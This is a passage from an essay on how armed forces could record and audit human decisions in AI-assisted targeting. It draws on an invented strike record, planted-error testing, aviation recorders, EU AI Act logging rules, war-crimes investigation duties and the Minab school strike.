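An organisation chart proves little about whether the officer could refuse. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, makes this point to companies preparing for the EU's AI Act. It looks for evidence such as a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that triggers an intervention and the route for referring a problem upwards. A targeting record would similarly include the order that assigned the decision to the officer. Whether the officer could realistically refuse also depends on what happened after earlier refusals, which no single file contains.

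The officer has to write down why the harm was not excessive, because no program can log a judgement. A useful reason includes the harm, the advantage and a fact that would have changed the decision. The record should also include any dissent and the officer's answer to it, because an answer to a specific objection is harder to copy from a previous file.

After an attack, investigators add the harm they find to the record. This is needed to check whether the forecasts were accurate, but it does not show whether the officer judged well at the time.

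### A record for one strike

The table below is an invented record for a better-run version of the strike on the four-storey building.

| Entry | What the record contains | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Building-finding program 4.2, with the target profile of 3 May; casualty program 2.1 | Software |
| Inputs and their dates | Phone signals from 06:00 today; drone video from 05:40 today; an informant's report from eight months ago; last year's population table | Software |
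| Output and uncertainty | "Command post", a label that was right in six of ten tests in towns; six deaths, with a likely range of two to 14 | Software |
| What the screen showed | The label, the address and the figure six; the officer opened the range and the test results at 08:07 | Software |
| Other sources | Notes on new video from 07:30, showing armed sentries, radio masts and children on the first floor | Analyst |
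| Time spent | File open from 08:04 to 08:16, including four minutes of video | Software |
| Precautions | A smaller bomb, and a strike at 10:30 instead of 09:00 so that the bakery queue has gone; the forecast falls to three deaths, with a likely range of zero to eight | Planning staff |
| Military advantage | The post directs the guns shelling the river crossing; losing it should silence them for about a day | Officer |
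| Dissent | The population table is too low, because displaced families have arrived; with twice as many residents, the forecast is six deaths | Analyst |
| Why the harm is not excessive | "Three deaths, or six if the analyst is right, are acceptable to get the brigade across today. I would refuse if the crossing slipped to next week." | Officer |
| Authority | A colonel, under a written order from the division commander, with power to approve, refuse or suspend | Headquarters |
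| Last check | Live video at 10:26 showed no change; release at 10:30 | Aircrew |
| Harm found afterwards | Same day: one civilian dead. Three weeks later: five dead, two wounded, bakery destroyed | Assessment team |

Someone who was not there can challenge the reasoning in this record. A label that is right six times in ten is weak evidence for a strike, so the case depends on the analyst's notes about the sentries and masts. A critic could ask why the staff did not wait until the children had left. If the crossing is postponed at 09:30, anyone who hears of it will know from the officer's last sentence that the strike is no longer justified.

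The five deaths found later are within the forecast range but closer to the analyst's figure, so the staff should probably replace the population table. The casualty program counts only people, so it did not forecast the loss of the bakery. The omission illustrates why some legal scholars argue that forces should measure the same kinds of harm before and after a strike. The assessment team should add its findings as new entries, dated and signed, and leave the earlier ones unchanged.

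### What only many records can show

A skilled writer could produce that record without having thought about the strike. The time log would show that the file was open even if the officer was on the telephone. Evidence that officers think about their decisions therefore has to come partly from patterns across hundreds of files.

A headquarters can start by recording how often officers override the software. The rate alone is ambiguous, much as a ResQu score is, but changes in it can be revealing. Suppose an officer refused 8 per cent of proposals until a superior complained about slow approvals, and has refused none since. The officer still has written authority to refuse but has apparently stopped using it. An auditor should also look for targets that one officer refused and a second approved an hour later without new evidence.

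Review times are more useful for identifying bad reviews than for confirming good ones. If officers approved 300 of 500 files in less time than the attached video lasts, they did not watch the whole video in those 300 cases. The same data can show whether reviews get shorter towards the end of a night shift or when a campaign speeds up.

Neither measure shows whether officers notice mistakes. For that, auditors need files whose mistakes they already know about.

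### Seeding errors on purpose

Airport security has for years used software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener notices. A headquarters could test its staff in the same way with files on invented targets. One file might contain a ten-year-old classification, and another a video in which children walk into a supposed barracks.

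The seeded buildings have to be fictional, and the system has to stop an approved seed before it reaches anyone with a weapon. The officer should learn the result straight after deciding. Auditors also need to mix in files they know are right, because an officer could catch every seeded error by refusing everything.

A perfect score proves less than it seems to. If officers miss a share *m* of errors, the chance that they catch all 60 in a test is:

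*(1 − m)⁶⁰*

This chance falls to 5 per cent when *m* is about 0.049. Finding all 60 seeded errors therefore rules out only miss rates above about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A single miss raises that limit to nearly 8 per cent. To show at the same confidence level that officers miss fewer than one error in 100, a headquarters would need 299 seeded errors and no misses.

If the software proposes 1,000 targets and mislabels 40, a check that misses 5 per cent of errors lets two through. Commanders who cited the perfect score as proof that the check was reliable would overlook those two mislabelled targets.

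A pooled score can also hide a careless officer. Suppose 20 officers share the 60 seeds, three each. An officer who misses a third of errors on average still has a 30 per cent chance of catching all three.

If auditors seed one file in 50, they need 3,000 files to reach 60 seeds. A headquarters that handles 100 files a day would process that many in a month. One that handles ten a week would need almost six years, so it would have to pool its results with those of other headquarters or hold rehearsals.

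Rehearsals usually contain far more errors than real work does, so they tend to overstate how well people catch them. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Planting errors in real work at a low rate therefore measures officers' performance more accurately than an exam, and it may keep them more alert.

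Auditors can test target verification by planting cases whose correct answer they know. They can't plant an "excessive" strike in the same way, because reasonable commanders disagree about how much harm is excessive. But they can send the same file to 40 officers and change one fact for half of them. If 18 of 20 officers approve a strike on a supply lorry with a forecast of six deaths, and 18 of the other 20 approve it with a forecast of 60, the forecast evidently made little difference. That would be strong evidence that nobody was judging proportionality, whatever reasons they had written down.

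### What armed forces and other fields already record

American targeting staff keep an electronic folder on each target with its location, its function and the intelligence behind it. They also record the collateral damage estimate and any restrictions on the strike. A separate set of records begins after an attack. An instruction of December 2023 required commands to assess reports of civilian harm and decide whether an American operation had more likely than not caused it, and a 2017 law required annual reports to Congress. No published American rule appears to require an officer to explain in writing why the expected harm was acceptable.

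Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements such as altitude and control positions. The cockpit voice recorder has traditionally kept two hours of sound, which is often too little. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the incident. A law passed that year requires American airliners to have 25-hour voice recorders by 2030.

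Aviation law also limits how people may use the recordings. American rules bar the Federal Aviation Administration from using a voice recording to fine a pilot or take away a licence, and they bar accident investigators from publishing the audio. A court can still let the parties to a lawsuit hear it if a fair trial requires that. Under the international rules, a state may release a recording for other purposes only if the benefit outweighs the damage to future investigations. Pilots accept cockpit microphones partly because of these limits, and the copilot's objection over Überlingen is known only because one was recording.

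In medicine, record-keeping rules have covered the software more than the decision. In January 2024 the US health department issued rules requiring certified patient-record systems to give users background information on the predictive tools they supply, including who developed a tool, what data trained it and how well it performed in tests. For advice based on fixed clinical rules, the systems also had to be able to export what the software suggested, what the user did, who the user was and when, but this did not apply to predictive models, which are harder to check. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping the requirement to provide background information on AI tools, often called "model cards", because it considered this a burden on developers.

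The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to keep logs. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For remote biometric identification, the log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input that produced a match
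- the people who verified the result

Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system, and also requires them to monitor it and assign competent people to oversee it.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and policing, but an amending law in force since 27 July, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for those uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

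The amending law did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but it lets the European Commission limit Articles 12 and 19 for some AI in regulated products if other EU safety law protects people at least as well. It does not let the Commission limit Article 26, so the organisation using the system would keep its logging duty even if the manufacturer lost some of its own.

The Act does not cover military systems, and its biometric log would record too little for targeting in any case. It would record which officer confirmed a match and which database the match came from, but not how old the database entry was or what the officer looked at before confirming.

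### Whether the law of armed conflict requires a record

The Geneva Conventions require states to record the prisoners they hold and the enemy dead they find, but neither the Conventions nor Additional Protocol I requires a commander to write down a proportionality judgement. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons might have moved the law towards such a requirement, but negotiators removed traceability from their text.

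The better legal argument starts from the duty to investigate. States must search for people suspected of grave breaches, the most serious violations of the Conventions and the Protocol. One of these is wilfully launching an attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Customary law extends the duty to all war crimes that a state's own forces may have committed. Investigators need evidence of what an officer saw to establish what the officer knew.

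This argument clearly supports a duty to preserve existing records. It is less certain that it also requires a force to create records, since a state can reply that it will interview the witnesses. That reply is weaker when the information came from software rather than from a person. An officer may remember a conversation about one target but is unlikely to remember one screen out of hundreds, and a program that its supplier has since retrained cannot reproduce what it displayed.

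The Geneva Academy, a research institute, and the ICRC have written 16 guidelines on investigating violations. The guidelines treat recording information as one of the early stages of an investigation. They do not bind states, but they show what specialists consider good practice.

Records can also protect an officer. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein, a German officer in Afghanistan, called in an American air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz. The strike killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. Klein said he had believed only insurgents were there, and German prosecutors dropped the case. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found their investigation adequate, noting that radio recordings and infrared video from the aircraft, which nobody could have tampered with, supported his account.

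The same recordings could have led to his conviction if they had contradicted him. They did not show whether he should have doubted the informant he relied on. A record of any other sources consulted would have helped to settle that.

### The entry that would have exposed Minab

The most useful entry at Minab would have been the date of the last observation that supported the military label. The New York Times (2026) reported that the target coding the Defense Intelligence Agency passed to Central Command still labelled the school a military target. The newspaper's study of satellite images found that workers had removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. The building had been separate from the base since 2016 at the latest, so any observation that supported the label was probably about ten years old or more.

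The record has to show what a reviewer saw and whether it still fitted the label. A "last reviewed" date alone could have given a planner more confidence in the wrong label. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, someone reviewed the building again after 2019 without updating the main database.

Recording where each source got its information would also have helped. If the database, the target file and the list in Maven all carried the label "military", a busy planner might have counted them as three independent sources. The record would have shown a single old classification that people had copied twice.

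The analyst's 2019 note would not have appeared in the record, because it was in an unconnected system. A date check works even when nobody knows about the contrary evidence.

The check has to come before approval, because a form that staff complete after a strike would have saved nobody. The system should not pass on any fixed target until someone has opened a recent image of it. Staff could still enter today's date without examining the image, so the system should store the image and log how long it was open. Searching 1,000 targets for labels with no supporting observation in the past year would take seconds, but looking at the images would take days of analysts' work, and a headquarters in a hurry would be tempted to switch the requirement off. The record should at least show who switched it off.

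### Objections to keeping such records

Armed forces will object first that the records could expose secrets. An enemy who obtained a file listing every source behind a strike would learn which phones the force can intercept and which informants are still alive. Storing thousands of these files in one place would also attract spies. These risks are real, but most of the information is already in classified systems, and the records need not be published. They can identify each informant by a code that only a few people can look up.

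Secrecy also protects institutions from embarrassment, and outsiders can rarely tell which purpose it serves. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Pete Hegseth on 8 October about civilian deaths in Iran, including those at Minab. The Straits Times reported that a draft Senate bill, like the House version, would try to force the release of the Minab report and other investigations of civilian harm. If an inspector with security clearance already held the underlying records, the Pentagon's decision about when to publish would matter less.

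Keeping these records should not cause much delay. The software supplies five of the 13 entries in the model record. If an officer takes three minutes to write their own sentences for each target, 1,000 targets would take 50 hours, or two hours each for 25 officers. Troops under fire cannot stop to type, and nobody should ask them to. They could record their reasons aloud or write them down that evening, as long as the record shows which they did.

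The objection about self-protective writing is harder to answer. Officers who expect a lawyer to read their reasons will write for the lawyer, and after a month every file may contain the same safe paragraph. A language model can now vary that paragraph for each file, so a search for repeated wording will catch only officers who reuse text. Asking officers to name a fact that would have changed their decision helps a little, because staff can check whether that fact later changed and whether anyone reacted. Spoken reasons are also harder to polish than typed ones. Auditors should still treat written reasons as weaker evidence than logs and seeded errors, which do not depend on what the officer chooses to say.

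The aviation model offers a partial remedy. A force could promise not to use the records for routine discipline over honest mistakes, but still use them in cases of suspected crime, falsified entries or deliberate failure to look. Officers would then have less reason to write defensively. The promise could not protect them as fully as it protects pilots, because a state has to investigate possible war crimes. It would also be hard to explain to a bereaved family that a file exists but nobody may use it against the person who approved the strike. Compensation from the state would not require proof of anyone's guilt, so the family should at least be able to use the record to claim it.

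Hindsight may mislead investigators who read the files. After 150 deaths, an old date in the corner of a screen looks like an obvious warning. A frozen record helps because it shows only what the officer had at the time, but it also preserves every faint warning among thousands of harmless details. To test their reaction, investigators could mix the file with 19 others from the same day and give all 20, without outcomes, to experienced officers. If most of the officers question the file under investigation but few of the other files, a reasonable commander would probably have questioned it too. If they question all 20 or none, the fault is more likely to lie with the procedure than with one officer.

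Finally, auditors cannot read every log from a large campaign, but they do not need to. They can search for specific problems, such as old labels or very short reviews, and then read a random sample. As with seeded errors, even if 60 random files contain no serious fault, about one in 20 of all the files could still have one. Software can read the rest and will probably find problems that the sample misses. But an auditor who accepts the software's all-clear without checking it is in the same position as an officer who accepts a label unchecked, so auditors need to be tested with seeded errors too.

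### Who should hold the records, and for how long

The headquarters has to keep a working copy of the records, because its staff need past results to correct their forecasts. It should not hold the only copy, since its commanders have the most to lose if the records reflect badly on them. A second copy should go to a body outside the chain of command that ordered the strike, such as a military inspector general who also reports to the legislature.

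If the full file is too sensitive to move, the headquarters can send the inspector a digital fingerprint of it on the day of the strike. A standard formula called a hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing even one comma in the file produces a different string. The string reveals nothing about the target. Years later, the inspector can run the same formula on the file, and if the strings match, nobody has altered the file since. The fingerprint does not show that the original entries were true. If someone deletes the file, the fingerprint proves that it existed but cannot restore it.

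The supplier should keep each version of its program with the test results, so that investigators can run the version that produced a disputed output. It does not need the target files, and it should not be able to change the logs, because it would be a party to any dispute over whether the software or its users failed. Preventing such changes takes care when the supplier's staff maintain the system, since people who maintain a system can often edit its logs. The Los Angeles Times reports that Palantir employees, some with high-level security clearances, work inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running.

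The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be far too short for war. Under that rule, logs from the morning of the Minab strike could have been lawfully deleted on 28 August, before the UN mission published its findings in September and while the Pentagon's investigation was still open. Criminal cases take much longer. Croatian forces shelled Knin in 1995, and the appeal judges ruled in 2012. The Rome Statute sets no time limit for prosecuting war crimes.

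A force should keep the decision record for every strike for as long as anyone involved could still face trial, which usually means several decades. Text and still images take up little space, but raw video and full screen recordings take up much more. A force could delete those recordings after perhaps five years unless someone has reported civilian harm or opened an investigation. The force should keep files on refused targets for as long as files on strikes. Without them, an auditor could not calculate an override rate or tell whether the officer who approved a building was the first person asked.
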